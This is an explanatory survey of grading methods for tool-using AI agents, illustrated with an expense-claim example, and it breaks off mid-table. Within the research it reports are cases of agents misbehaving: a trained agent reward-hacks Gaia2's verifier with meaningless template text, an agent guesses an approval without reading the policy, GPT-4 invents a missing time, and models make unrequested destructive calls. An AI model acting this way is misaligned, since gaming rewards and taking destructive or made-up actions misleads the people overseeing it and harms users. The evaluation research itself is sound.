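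The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average joint success rate of 34.95% across three ways of interacting with the user. When the user gave all the instructions at once, 52.65% of its runs ended in the right state, and 41.60% also contained every reference call. So about a fifth of the runs that ended in the right state lacked at least one call that the annotators considered necessary. For Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, it was about a third.

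The joint score doesn't show whether these agents guessed, like C, or found another sound route, like D. Agreement between annotators doesn't show this either, because two people who work with the same tools may both overlook the same shortcut. Somebody would have to read a sample of the rejected runs to find out.

The process check also helps identify runs in which the agent makes every reference call but still leaves the database in the wrong state. When Gemini received its instructions over several turns of ordinary conversation, 47.08% of its runs contained all the reference calls, but only 36.21% also ended in the right state.

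### BFCL: comparing results instead of calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard compares what calls return, which is somewhat less rigid than matching the calls themselves. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe it as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Its multi-turn tests use simulated services such as a file system, a messaging account and a travel agency. Each conversation has several scripted user requests, each with a list of reference calls.

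In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read a March 2026 version of the checker's code. The checker processes each turn as follows.

1. The program translates the model's output into calls and silently drops any step it cannot translate.
2. It runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another, starting from the same configuration.
3. It compares the public state of the two copies, which must be identical.
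4. It checks that every result of the reference calls appears among the results the agent has obtained so far, in any order. If the reference obtains the same result twice, so must the agent.

A turn also fails if the reference contains calls but the agent makes none, and the whole conversation fails if the agent exceeds the step limit.

On the expense claim, runs A and B would both pass this check. Run C would fail because its results never include the policy text. Run D would also fail because its script returns one combined printout, which doesn't equal any of the three separate results. Comparing results therefore gives an agent more freedom in how it makes a call, but a run can still fail for dividing the work differently from the annotator.

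Extra calls don't lower the score as long as the final public state is right and the required results are present. An agent that reads the same inbox four times, or deletes a file and then recreates it, gets the same score as one that makes only the reference calls. The comparison also skips any part of the state whose name begins with an underscore. The file system's current directory is one of these hidden parts, so the checker doesn't detect that an agent has moved to the wrong folder unless a later call reveals it.

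Because the user is scripted, an agent that asks for permission before deleting a file gets no answer, makes no call, and fails the turn. In the base category, 322 of the 734 turns with a reference contain at least one destructive call, and no confirmation precedes any of them.

### Which extra calls should count?

CAREFUL-Bench keeps BFCL's tasks and checker but penalizes some extra calls. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions in the simulators and compared the state before and after to find out which ones change something. Four annotators, two people and two language models, then judged which changes are destructive, meaning that they cannot be undone or that they affect other people. The researchers cautiously counted a function as destructive if any of the four did, which gave 24 functions.

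A program then replays each recorded conversation alongside the reference. The conversation passes the stricter standard, "success under effect safety", only if BFCL accepts it, the agent made no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and the agent did not duplicate any write that has a further effect when repeated. The program also reports redundant reads and how many tokens they use, but these reads don't cause a run to fail.

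The new and old rankings of 11 open models on the base category were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the gaps between scores changed more. Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested alongside the open models, fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and overtook it. The Llama model had made 48 unrequested destructive calls and Sonnet 17. In another category, where a function the agent needs is missing at first, the Llama model made 104 such calls, because models tended to substitute a destructive function for the missing one. Sonnet made fewer destructive calls on the base tasks but many extra reads, with 459 beyond the reference, when the references contain only 532 reads in total.

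The number of destructive calls depends heavily on how the annotators define "destructive". Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls under one annotator's definition and 201 under the final one, largely because the annotators disagreed about a command that can overwrite files. The ranking of models hardly changed, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single count.

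Kovalenko and Redchych also replaced the silent user with a program that answers proposals, approving a destructive action only if the reference contains it. Haiku's average score on BFCL's own check rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, but most other models gained little or nothing. The questions that helped were mostly requests for clarification. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, Haiku completed only six with every such call confirmed, and no other model completed more than one. Labelling functions as read-only or destructive in their descriptions made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested.

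### How far can the calls run?

A list of required calls says little about the calls that fail along the way. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measure these failures without comparing the run with a reference sequence. A prefix is the first *k* calls of a run, and it is executable if every call in it works in the state that the earlier calls have left. A program replays the calls and checks, among other things, that the tool exists, the arguments are valid, and any record they refer to is there. The position of the first call that fails is the first-error depth. If none of the *T* calls fails, the depth is *T* + 1. The share of the run completed before the first error is then:

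(first-error depth − 1) / *T*

In the paper's example, an agent must delete a contact. It first passes the phone number where the tool requires the contact's identifier, and the tool rejects the call. It then searches for the contact, obtains the identifier, and deletes the contact. The agent completes the task, but the first-error depth is 1 and the score is 0. An agent that searched first and then deleted would score 1.

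Rezaeian and colleagues applied the measure to 6,768 runs on three benchmarks, including BFCL. They compared agents that follow a plan written in advance with agents whose plan a language model checks before the first call. With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, both designs succeeded in 94% of tasks. However, only 47% of the runs with an unchecked plan were free of failed calls, compared with 94% of those with a checked plan. The advantage was inconsistent on airline and retail support tasks, perhaps because a plan goes out of date as the user replies.

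The difference was greatest for agents using Llama 4 Maverick with an unchecked plan. Of 200 runs on BFCL, only 10 had no failed call, and all 10 succeeded. Another 138 succeeded after at least one call had failed. The overall success rate can be split into these two parts:

success = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Here *q* is the share of runs without a failed call, *s* is the success rate of those runs, and *r* is the success rate of the others. With *q* = 0.05, *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.726, the overall success rate is 74%. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that the agent had recovered from a failed call in 93% of the successful runs.

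How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed call. A rejected search wastes a moment, and an agent that learns from the error message may be working sensibly. The score also depends heavily on when an error occurs. Run B would score 1/12 if its first mistyped file name came at the second of its 12 calls, but 9/12 if it came at the tenth, the last read before the decision.

On the expense claim, run D gets full marks under this measure, though not under the call list, because all three of its calls work. Run C also gets full marks unless the task makes reading the policy a precondition for recording a decision, since an agent can approve a payment without knowing the limit.

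## Why do some graders check only the actions that change something?

The argument for listing only write actions in a reference is that there are usually fewer ways to make the right changes than to gather the facts behind them. Meta's Gaia2 benchmark uses such lists, and the grader that checks them is part of ARE, Meta's platform for simulated environments.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 800 scenarios that annotators wrote for a simulated smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, chat, calendar and cab booking. The simulated world changes while the agent works. For example, a friend may reply to a message or a driver may cancel a ride. Another 320 scenarios are copies of existing ones, altered so that tools fail at random or the agent can reach the apps only by messaging other agents.

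The reference for each scenario is "the minimal sequence of write actions needed to solve a task". A message to the user counts as a write action. In "search" scenarios, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, that message is the only write action in the reference, so the grader in effect checks the final answer. Other scenarios need a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.

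The designers intend each scenario to have only one set of write actions that solves it. If they succeed, the reference is minimal in two senses, since no write can be left out and no shorter set exists. The reference does not show how much evidence the agent needs.

### How the verifier works

Annotators arrange the write actions in a graph that shows which depend on which. When the agent finishes its turn, a program called the ARE Verifier compares the agent's write actions with this graph.

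1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. If any count differs from the reference, the run fails.
2. It sorts the reference actions so that each comes after the ones it depends on. For each in turn, it looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and that it has not already matched.
3. It compares the arguments. Some must be identical, such as the identifier of the email that the agent is answering. For flexible ones, such as the text of a message, a language model sees the user's task and both versions, and decides whether they are equivalent.
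4. It checks causality, meaning that the agent had already performed every action on which this one depends.
5. If the reference specifies a delay, it checks the timing.
6. The run passes only if every reference action has a match.

The timing check allows an action to come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. In one scenario, the agent must ask colleagues which of them will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes, so it must place the order between 175 and 205 seconds after sending the messages.

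Some scenarios have several turns, and the verifier checks each one before the next begins. In an example from *ARE*, the user wants the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password and forward it to their father when it arrives. The agent asks in a chat app, but the mother replies by email. The annotator scheduled her reply assuming the agent would ask, so continuing the simulation would make little sense if the agent hadn't asked.

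### All four expense-claim runs pass

In the expense claim, runs A, B, C and D all pass because each records the decision once and then notifies the employee once, both with the right arguments. Run B's seven wasted calls don't count against it because they are all reads or attempted reads. Run D can use its script without penalty. Run C also passes, although its agent never saw the policy.

The verifier is much stricter about writes, as some variations on run A show.

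| Change to run A | Result | Check that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads every file three times | Pass | None |
| The agent never opens the policy | Pass | None |
| The agent notifies the employee twice | Fail | Count |
| The agent approves the wrong claim, then corrects the mistake | Fail | Count |
| The agent records "refused" | Fail | Exact comparison |
| The message says that the claim was refused | Fail | Language model |
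| The agent notifies the employee before recording the decision | Fail | Causality |

A verifier that ignores reads misses more when an agent can easily guess the arguments of its writes. An agent is very unlikely to guess the identifier of an email or the ages of twenty contacts, so if these are right, it has almost certainly looked them up. In most of the scenarios that call for a series of writes, the agent has to read something to fill in the arguments. Run C's agent also had to find the claim number and the employee's address, and could guess only the decision. The risk of passing a guess is therefore greatest for approvals, refusals and other choices among a few options, which include some of the most important decisions.

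A designer could reduce this risk, without grading any reads, by requiring the agent to state the limit that applied in its message to the employee. Run C's agent would then have to guess €60 as well as "approved". But this only works for facts that belong in the output, and a refund agent would not normally tell the customer everything it had checked.

### Why reading is free

Froger and colleagues call their verifier "goal-oriented" rather than "path-optimal". Agents may read as much as they like, within a limit of 200 steps and the amount of text the model can process. Models that made more calls tended to score higher in the tests, which the researchers take as a sign that exploration matters. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't prove that extra reads caused the higher scores. But a grader that penalized every unexpected read might well have penalized useful exploration.

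Letting agents read freely also makes the references easier to reuse. The same write actions solve a task whether the agent reads the contacts itself or asks another agent to do it, so the designers could produce the 320 altered scenarios without new annotations.

Extra calls and tokens still matter to whoever pays for the agent. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE*, a post that introduces the benchmark, argues that a model is "not as good" if it reaches the same solution far more slowly or with many more tokens. The benchmark's designers therefore report the average number of model calls and output tokens separately. Run B would pass, but its extra calls would count toward these figures.

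### How accurate is the verifier?

The researchers compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 450 runs by agents using various models. They also tested a simpler grader, in which a language model received all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once and decided whether the run passed. Both graders used Llama 3.3 70B. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted runs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of deserving runs that the grader accepted.

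| Grader | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE Verifier with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ARE Verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ARE Verifier with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs should have passed. The language model alone accepted roughly 100 runs that should have failed. Its 72% agreement with the labels is only about three points higher than a grader would get by failing every run. The full verifier accepted only one or two bad runs and rejected about seven good ones. The same language model was much more reliable when a program did the counting and matching and the model only judged whether two pieces of text were equivalent.

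However, the labels record the verdict that the verifier was expected to give, so the test shows that the verifier applies the annotations correctly, but not necessarily that the annotations are right. If an agent solved a task with a write action that was different from the annotated one but equally good, a labeller who followed the verifier's rules would have marked the run as a failure, and the test would have counted the verifier's rejection as correct.

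### Gaia2 scores

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* gives the share of scenarios passed, averaged over three runs. The total also includes the altered scenarios, which the table leaves out.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 69.2% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1% | 60.6% | 27.3% | 42.1% | 8.5% | 37.8% |
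| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2% | 36.0% | 8.3% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 20.1% |

As of June 2026, Meta had submitted every entry on the leaderboard, all in September 2025, so the scores are of little use for judging current models.

GPT-5 scored zero on the time scenarios mostly because it responded slowly. The simulated clock keeps running while a model generates its response, and GPT-5 missed the windows for acting. When the researchers made every action take one simulated second, however long the response took, GPT-5 passed 34.4% of these scenarios. A failed timing check can therefore mean the agent chose the right action but took too long.

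Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the verifier's verdicts depend partly on the language model it uses. Meta used Llama 3.3 70B for its own results, while *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-5 mini as both the agent and the judge. In Meta's test, the verifier rejected 5% of the good runs with Llama, for which the researchers had tuned the instructions, and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7.

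### Why not just compare the final state?

ARE gives two main reasons for checking the sequence of writes instead of comparing only the final state of the apps. First, unlike BFCL's state comparison, this check distinguishes an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. That difference may matter for safety. Second, annotators find a list of actions easier to write and understand than a list of differences between two states of a phone.

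The first reason is convincing when other people notice the mistake. If the agent emails the wrong person and then the right one, the second email doesn't undo the first. The reason is less convincing for a private calendar entry that was wrong for two seconds. The verifier fails both agents at the first step because each made one extra write, so they get the same mark as an agent that never noticed its mistake. A developer who wants agents to check and repair their own work may prefer to combine a state comparison with a separate list of actions that can't be undone.

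Froger and colleagues also argue that checking each action lets a grader assign credit more precisely. In principle, a program that matches actions one by one could report that an agent got eight out of nine right. But the ARE Verifier returns only a pass or a failure, so a run with eight of the nine actions correct scores the same as a run with none.

### Are there really no equivalent write actions?

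The method assumes that no other set of write actions would solve the task equally well. The phone has two messaging apps, Messages and Chats. If the reference uses one, an agent that sends the same text through the other fails. Equivalent writes are common in ordinary work. An agent can send one email to two people or a separate email to each, and it can move a meeting by editing it or by deleting it and creating a new one. In the expense claim, the request to "tell the employee" could mean sending an email or a chat message.

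The designers deal with this by controlling the tasks. They ask annotators to state the user's preferences clearly and to keep the agent's messages short and easy to check. One annotator writes the request and a reference, two others each write their own reference without seeing the earlier ones, and a fourth compares all three. If one annotator used Messages and another used Chats, the fourth can reject the scenario or make the request more specific. The designers also look at how often models pass each scenario, since one that no model passes may be impossible or badly specified. They found various broken scenarios this way.

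These checks are likely to catch the obvious alternatives. If all three annotators overlook a valid action, it will show up in the pass rates only if the omission makes nearly every model fail. If a fifth of agents choose that action, the scenario will just look a little harder than it is. The researchers don't report how often this happens.

Precise requests also make the tasks less natural. In scenarios that test whether an agent adapts to events, the request has to specify when the agent should report back and what it may do if something changes. According to the annotator guidelines, it is hard to be this precise while keeping the request realistic and not giving away the solution. The assumption is reasonable for a carefully worded request on a simulated phone, but much harder to defend for a vague one such as "sort out my travel for next week".

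### When the reference becomes a reward

Developers can also use a grader to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 458 Gaia2 scenarios. They tested it on 189 others with different simulated users, so it could not rely on remembering a user's contacts or emails.

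A grader's mistakes do more harm in training than in testing. If a grader wrongly accepts one unusual run in a test, the score is slightly too high. In training, the model may produce more and more runs of that kind because they earn a reward.

In Meta's early experiments with the verifier, the agent learned to fill its final message in search scenarios with increasingly complex code. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The agent said it could now count the events, then sent a message with a heading for the answer and nested template commands where the name should have been. The message contained no useful information, but the language model that compared it with the reference accepted it.

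The researchers added another check, in which a language model judges whether the agent's messages are sensible, whatever the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further ones in later experiments. It is less clear whether it would stop a stronger model trained for longer. The verifier's precision of 0.99 doesn't settle this, because it was measured on a sample of runs by various existing models, and a model in training may find failures that those runs don't contain.

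Search scenarios were probably easy to exploit because they have only one write action, and its main argument is free text. When an agent must also supply identifiers, the verifier checks them for an exact match, so strange text won't pass. Even so, the researchers expect reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) to be a problem for tasks with many writes. They propose giving the verifier better tools or more computing power than the agent.

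An agent can also earn reward through bad habits that break none of the verifier's rules. Suppose nine out of ten expense claims are payable. An agent that approves every claim without opening the policy will pass 90% of the time, so reading the policy can improve its reward only on the remaining 10%. Run B also earns full reward despite its repeated reads. The verifier doesn't directly penalize unnecessary reads, and it penalizes carelessness only when it leads to a wrong write.

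The all-or-nothing reward causes a different problem on hard tasks, because a model that never passes gets no signal about which attempts came closer to passing. Gaia2's annotators can attach a step-by-step solution to a scenario, which researchers can reword as a hint when the task is too hard for the agent being trained.

### EnvFactory: a reward with three parts

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts reads back into the reference and gives partial credit. The system uses language models to build simulated tools and write realistic requests. It produced 85 environments with 842 tools, and 953 conversations for reinforcement learning.

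The system generates the reference calls automatically. For each request, agents produce several candidate solutions, and the system picks the best one, removes redundant calls, and marks the arguments whose values don't affect correctness so that the grader can ignore them. The result is a full list of calls, including reads, from one successful run.

Xu and colleagues note that this list can't be the only standard, because a valid run may make independent reads in another order or ask a search tool for a different number of results. They also consider the final state insufficient on its own. Their reward combines the two and subtracts a penalty for length:

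*R* = *α* × *R*<sub>traj</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *R*<sub>state</sub> − *γ* × *P*<sub>length</sub>

*R*<sub>traj</sub> is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent's calls match the reference calls, and *R*<sub>state</sub> measures whether the final state is equivalent to the reference state. *P*<sub>length</sub> grows when the agent makes more calls than necessary. The weights *α* and *γ* determine how much each part counts.

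To test the mixture, the researchers trained models with five values of *α* from 0 to 1 and measured their accuracy on BFCL. An equal weighting (*α* = 0.5) gave the highest accuracy, 41.38%, beating either part alone. BFCL's own checker combines both kinds of check, so a reward that includes both has an advantage there. The experiment doesn't show that the mixture would also be best for an agent whose users care only about the outcome.

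The expense claim shows what each part contributes. Suppose we measure call matching by recall against the annotator's five calls and subtract 0.02 for each call beyond five. These choices are illustrative and are not EnvFactory's settings.

| Run | State only (*α* = 0) | Calls only (*α* = 1) | Equal weights | Equal weights with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the five listed calls) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
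| B (the same five, plus seven wasted) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| C (never reads the policy) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D (reads all three files with a script) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Unlike the ARE Verifier, the mixed reward is lower for run C than for run A, so an agent has some reason to read the policy. But run D still gets the lowest reward because its recall is low, so training on this reward would discourage the script.

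The length penalty also has to be small. Run C loses 0.10 for skipping the policy, and run B made seven wasted calls. If the penalty is more than about 0.014 per extra call, run B loses more than 0.10, and the agent that guessed earns a higher reward than the one that read everything and repeated itself.

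## How can intermediate evidence be graded when several routes are valid?

The mixed reward in the last example gave run D the lowest score because the reference was a list of calls and the agent's script wasn't on it. An annotator can avoid this by listing the facts the calls must establish. For example, "open the policy document" becomes "the agent has seen that the limit is €60". This is harder to annotate, because each fact needs a test that recognizes it in any form it appears. Two earlier benchmarks partly took this approach.

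### Milestones and forbidden events

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, wrote 1,032 scenarios for a simulated phone assistant with 34 tools. Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen, and some have "minefields", which are events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

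- The settings show that cellular service is on.
- The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments.
- After both of these, the agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments.
- The message database then holds a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The agent may turn on the service before or after it searches the contacts. It may also try to send the message, get an error, and only then discover that the service is off.

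To score a run, a program compares the milestones with the record after each turn and gives each comparison a similarity from 0 to 1. A setting must match exactly, while the text of a message earns partial credit for overlapping words. The program considers every way of pairing milestones with turns that respects the required order, and keeps the pairing with the highest average:

score = *k* × (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>*m*</sub>) / *m*

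Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*m*</sub> are the similarities for the *m* milestones, and *k* is 0 if the run matches a minefield and 1 otherwise. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message scores 2/4.

Partial credit helps a developer see how far a failed run got, but somebody has to choose a threshold to turn it into a pass or fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox run as a success if it scores above 0.55. Suppose the expense claim had five milestones, one for each of the annotator's calls. An agent that read all three files but never recorded a decision would score 3/5, or 0.6, and count as a success. Run C would also succeed, with a score of 4/5.

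Run D would score only 2/5. A write action changes the database whichever tool the agent used, but a read leaves nothing there to check. Lu and colleagues therefore wrote milestones for reads that name a specific tool, such as the contact search. As a result, their method allows agents more freedom in how they change data than in how they look it up.

Lu and colleagues used minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one, the agent needed the current time but had no tool for getting it. GPT-4 invented a time and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times. Calling that tool was a minefield, so GPT-4 scored 0. However, an agent can avoid minefields by doing very little. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on the impossible tasks and GPT-4 scored 33.6, although Mistral scored only 9.5 on tasks that needed several calls. Lu and colleagues attribute Mistral's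 high score on the impossible tasks to its weakness.

In SafeActBench, the agent must investigate before it declines to act. Lin and colleagues found that agents stopped too soon in 21.7% to 62.9% of the runs where they should have taken no action, depending on the model and harness.

### An automaton of acceptable paths

*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes each task as a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which call leads from one to another. In its example, a farm rover has to unlock its safety catch, move to a plant, scan it, open the valve, water the plant and log the result. A call that advances the task moves the automaton to a new state, while a call that changes nothing, such as an extra scan, leaves it in the same state. If the current state has no rule for a call, the call counts as harmful and the state doesn't change.

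The program removes the calls that changed nothing and compares what remains with every acceptable path. The main score is:

path correctness = 1 − 2*d* / (*m* + *n* + *d*)

Here *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two paths, and *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The run gets the score for the acceptable path it matches best. A variant also rewards calls in the right order. The other measures are the share of harmful calls, a version of that share that penalizes early mistakes more, and efficiency, which divides the length of an acceptable path by the number of calls the agent made.

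For example, an agent might send a message three times when it should send it once. The second and third calls are harmful, and efficiency is 1/3. If each position in the run has half the weight of the one before, the three calls have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the timing score is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. Repeated calls later in a long run lower the timing score less.

The automaton can also require a read. In one task, the agent must check whether a rule is in the terms of service before enforcing it. An agent that skipped the check left the environment in the right state, but its path correctness was 0.5. In the simulated environment for legal compliance, every run passed BFCL's check of the final state, but average path correctness was 0.41.

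For the expense claim, the automaton would accept the three reads in any order, followed by the decision and then the notification. Run C would have a path correctness of 0.8, since inserting one call repairs it. Two of its four calls, the decision and the notification, would count as harmful. The automaton doesn't allow a decision before the agent has read the policy, so it stays in a state where notifying the employee isn't allowed either.

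Run D would do worse. Unless the annotator had thought of the script, all three of its calls would count as harmful and its path correctness would be 0.45. Its efficiency would be undefined, since the formula doesn't cover runs shorter than every acceptable path. An automaton can contain many routes, but somebody has to list the calls in them in advance.

### How people built the evidence graphs

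Liu and colleagues built TAE-Bench on evidence graphs instead of lists of calls. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent applies stated rules or standard methods, such as checking receipts against a reimbursement policy. In the 43 strategy tasks, it must also infer something it hasn't been told, such as which country's holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. The researchers wrote 106 of the tasks and took 85 from existing benchmarks.

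Three experts solved each task independently, which gave 573 complete human solutions. The researchers then built each graph as follows.

1. They pooled the claims that the three solutions relied on.
2. They traced each claim to its source, such as a spreadsheet cell, a passage or a region of an image.
3. They merged claims that said the same thing and split compound claims into parts that a program could check separately.
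4. They worked backward from the required result to find support that all three experts had left unstated.
5. They linked each claim to the claims that support it and specified what would count as evidence for it.
6. They tested the checks on equivalent forms of the right evidence and on deliberate near misses, such as the right amount on the wrong receipt.

AI helped organize the material and write the checks, but people decided what to include and reviewed every graph. Together, the graphs have 11,846 nodes (the claims and required states) and 25,738 support relations, or about 62 nodes and 135 relations per task. AgentLens's tree is instead built by a program that merges passing runs.

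Some claims state that something doesn't exist, such as an invoice, and for these the annotators specify where the agent has to look. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) has a category of tests for such claims. If an agent reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident, 30% of its score depends on whether that answer is right and 70% on whether it searched the places where a review would be.

TAE-Bench cost about $12,000, or $63 per task, for task design, graph annotation and evaluation. Liu and colleagues don't break this down. If all the money had gone to the 573 human solutions, it would come to $21 each, with nothing left for building the graphs or running the models. The total therefore probably leaves out much of the researchers' own time, so it is a poor guide for another team's annotation budget.

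### From a receipt to a label

One task asks the agent to audit expense claims. Three nodes in the task's graph concern claim C04. The first is the content of the photographed receipt, and the second is the policy's rule on alcohol. Both support the third, which is that C04 belongs in the category "ALCOHOL".

The receipt check accepts either the relevant text or a view of the original image, so the agent may use text recognition or look at the picture. The category check requires "C04" and "ALCOHOL" to appear together. Checks apply only to what the agent was shown, so if a tool cuts off a long output and saves the rest to a file, the hidden part doesn't count until the agent opens that file.

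A program then gives every call one of four labels.

- **Error:** the call failed.
- **Repeat:** the agent had already made the same call successfully, with the same arguments.
- **Effective:** the call was the first to match a node, or it prepared a call that did.
- **Redundant:** the call worked and wasn't a repeat, but it neither matched a new node nor prepared a call that did.

The invented run below shows how the labels would apply to claim C04.

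| Call | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the folder to find the receipt's file name | Effective | The agent uses the name in a later call |
| Open the receipt under a mistyped name | Error | The call fails |
| View the receipt | Effective | First match for the receipt |
| Run text recognition on the same receipt | Redundant | No new fact |
| Read the policy | Effective | First match for the rule |
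| Read the policy again | Repeat | Same call, same arguments |
| Write a script that classifies the claim | Effective | The agent runs it next |
| Run the script, which prints "C04: ALCOHOL" | Effective | First match for the category |

The agent gets credit for preparation only if it leads to evidence. If the agent had never run the script, the call that wrote it would have been Redundant. When an agent writes several versions of a file, credit normally goes to the last version written before the file was used. The program recognizes such links from file names, commands and the structure of the code, so it can miss less obvious ones.

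The effective interaction rate (EIR) of a run is the share of its calls that are Effective:

EIR = effective calls / all calls except the final submission

The example scores 5/8. Each call counts only once, even if it matches several nodes. Liu and colleagues average each model's rate over the tasks it solved, weighting each task equally.

### Run C still gets full marks

For the expense claim, the nodes would be the claimed amount, the receipt total, the limit, the recorded decision and the notification. The table shows each run's EIR and whether the run would pass an additional rule that the agent must see the limit before recording the decision.

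| Run | Effective | Repeat | Error | EIR | Saw the limit before deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the five listed calls) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/5 = 1 | Yes |
| B (the same five, plus seven wasted) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5/12 = 0.42 | Yes |
| C (never reads the policy) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/4 = 1 | No |
| D (reads all three files with a script) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | Yes |

Run D now gets full marks, and run B's waste shows up. But run C also gets full marks, because every call it made was useful. EIR measures how many of the agent's calls contributed something, so calls the agent never made can't lower it.

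Only the additional rule detects the guess, and TAE-Bench has no such rule for its nodes. A run can succeed without matching every node, and a node can match even if the nodes that support it don't. The program that checks the final result can require particular operations when a task explicitly calls for them, but the graph sets no minimum.

If a task asks only for a grand total, one expert may calculate subtotals for each group while another adds up everything at once. The graph contains the subtotals because a sound solution used them, but a rule that every node must match would fail the second expert. Requiring only a result's supporting nodes to match first would cause a similar problem whenever an agent derived the result in a way the annotators hadn't linked to it.

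To catch run C, an annotator therefore has to mark individual nodes as mandatory. In the expense claim, the limit would be mandatory and a subtotal would be optional. Timing also matters, because an agent that recorded its decision before reading the policy would still match every node. SafeActBench accounts for both mandatory nodes and timing.

Requiring even a well-chosen node can cause sound work to be marked as failed. Suppose run D's script had extracted the limit from the policy, compared it with the receipt, and printed only "payable". The decision would be based on the policy, but the agent would never have seen the €60 limit. The annotator would have to accept this as another form of evidence, and would need to read the script to check that it used the policy.

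### What 27 models did

Liu and colleagues ran 27 models once on each task. All the models used the same harness and the same 27 general-purpose tools, so differences between vendors' own agent software didn't affect the comparison. The table gives the results for eight of the models. Call counts include failed runs, while EIR covers only successful ones.

| Model | Strategy tasks solved | EIR | Calls per task | Routine tasks solved | EIR | Calls per task |
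|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 17.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54.6% | 22.6 | 66.9% | 74.1% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 | 81.1% | 37.1% | 50.8 |
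| Gemini-4-Argon | 39.5% | 54.9% | 21.2 | 83.8% | 66.1% | 21.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.9% | 39.6% | 95.8 | 78.4% | 54.3% | 36.6 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, so a check of the final result ranks them equally. But about half of Astra's calls in its successful runs were Effective, compared with a third of Kimi's, and Kimi made more than twice as many calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each solved 18 strategy tasks, and the gap between them is even wider.

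These averages aren't directly comparable, because the models may have solved different tasks. A model that solves only the easier ones may get a higher EIR for that reason alone. To rule out this effect, Liu and colleagues also compared pairs of models on tasks that both had solved. On 105 such tasks, Gemini-4-Argon made 16.4 calls on average with an EIR of 68.0%, while the earlier Gemini-3.8-Flash made 36.0 calls with an EIR of 39.1%.

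A better model doesn't always have a higher EIR. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved far more tasks than Kimi-K3. On the 127 tasks that both solved, Kimi-K3.1-Pro made about three fewer calls per task, but its EIR was 2.6 percentage points lower. A developer who chose between them by EIR would pick the weaker model.

EIR also doesn't measure the effort that goes into failed runs, so it leaves out much of Kimi-K3's waste. Kimi-K3 failed 31.4% of the tasks and used 77.0% of its recorded tokens on them.

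### Thirty-two receipts

Four models audited 32 receipts in one task, and all reached the right result but organized the work very differently. A round is one response from the model, which may contain several tool calls.

| Model | How it read the receipts | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
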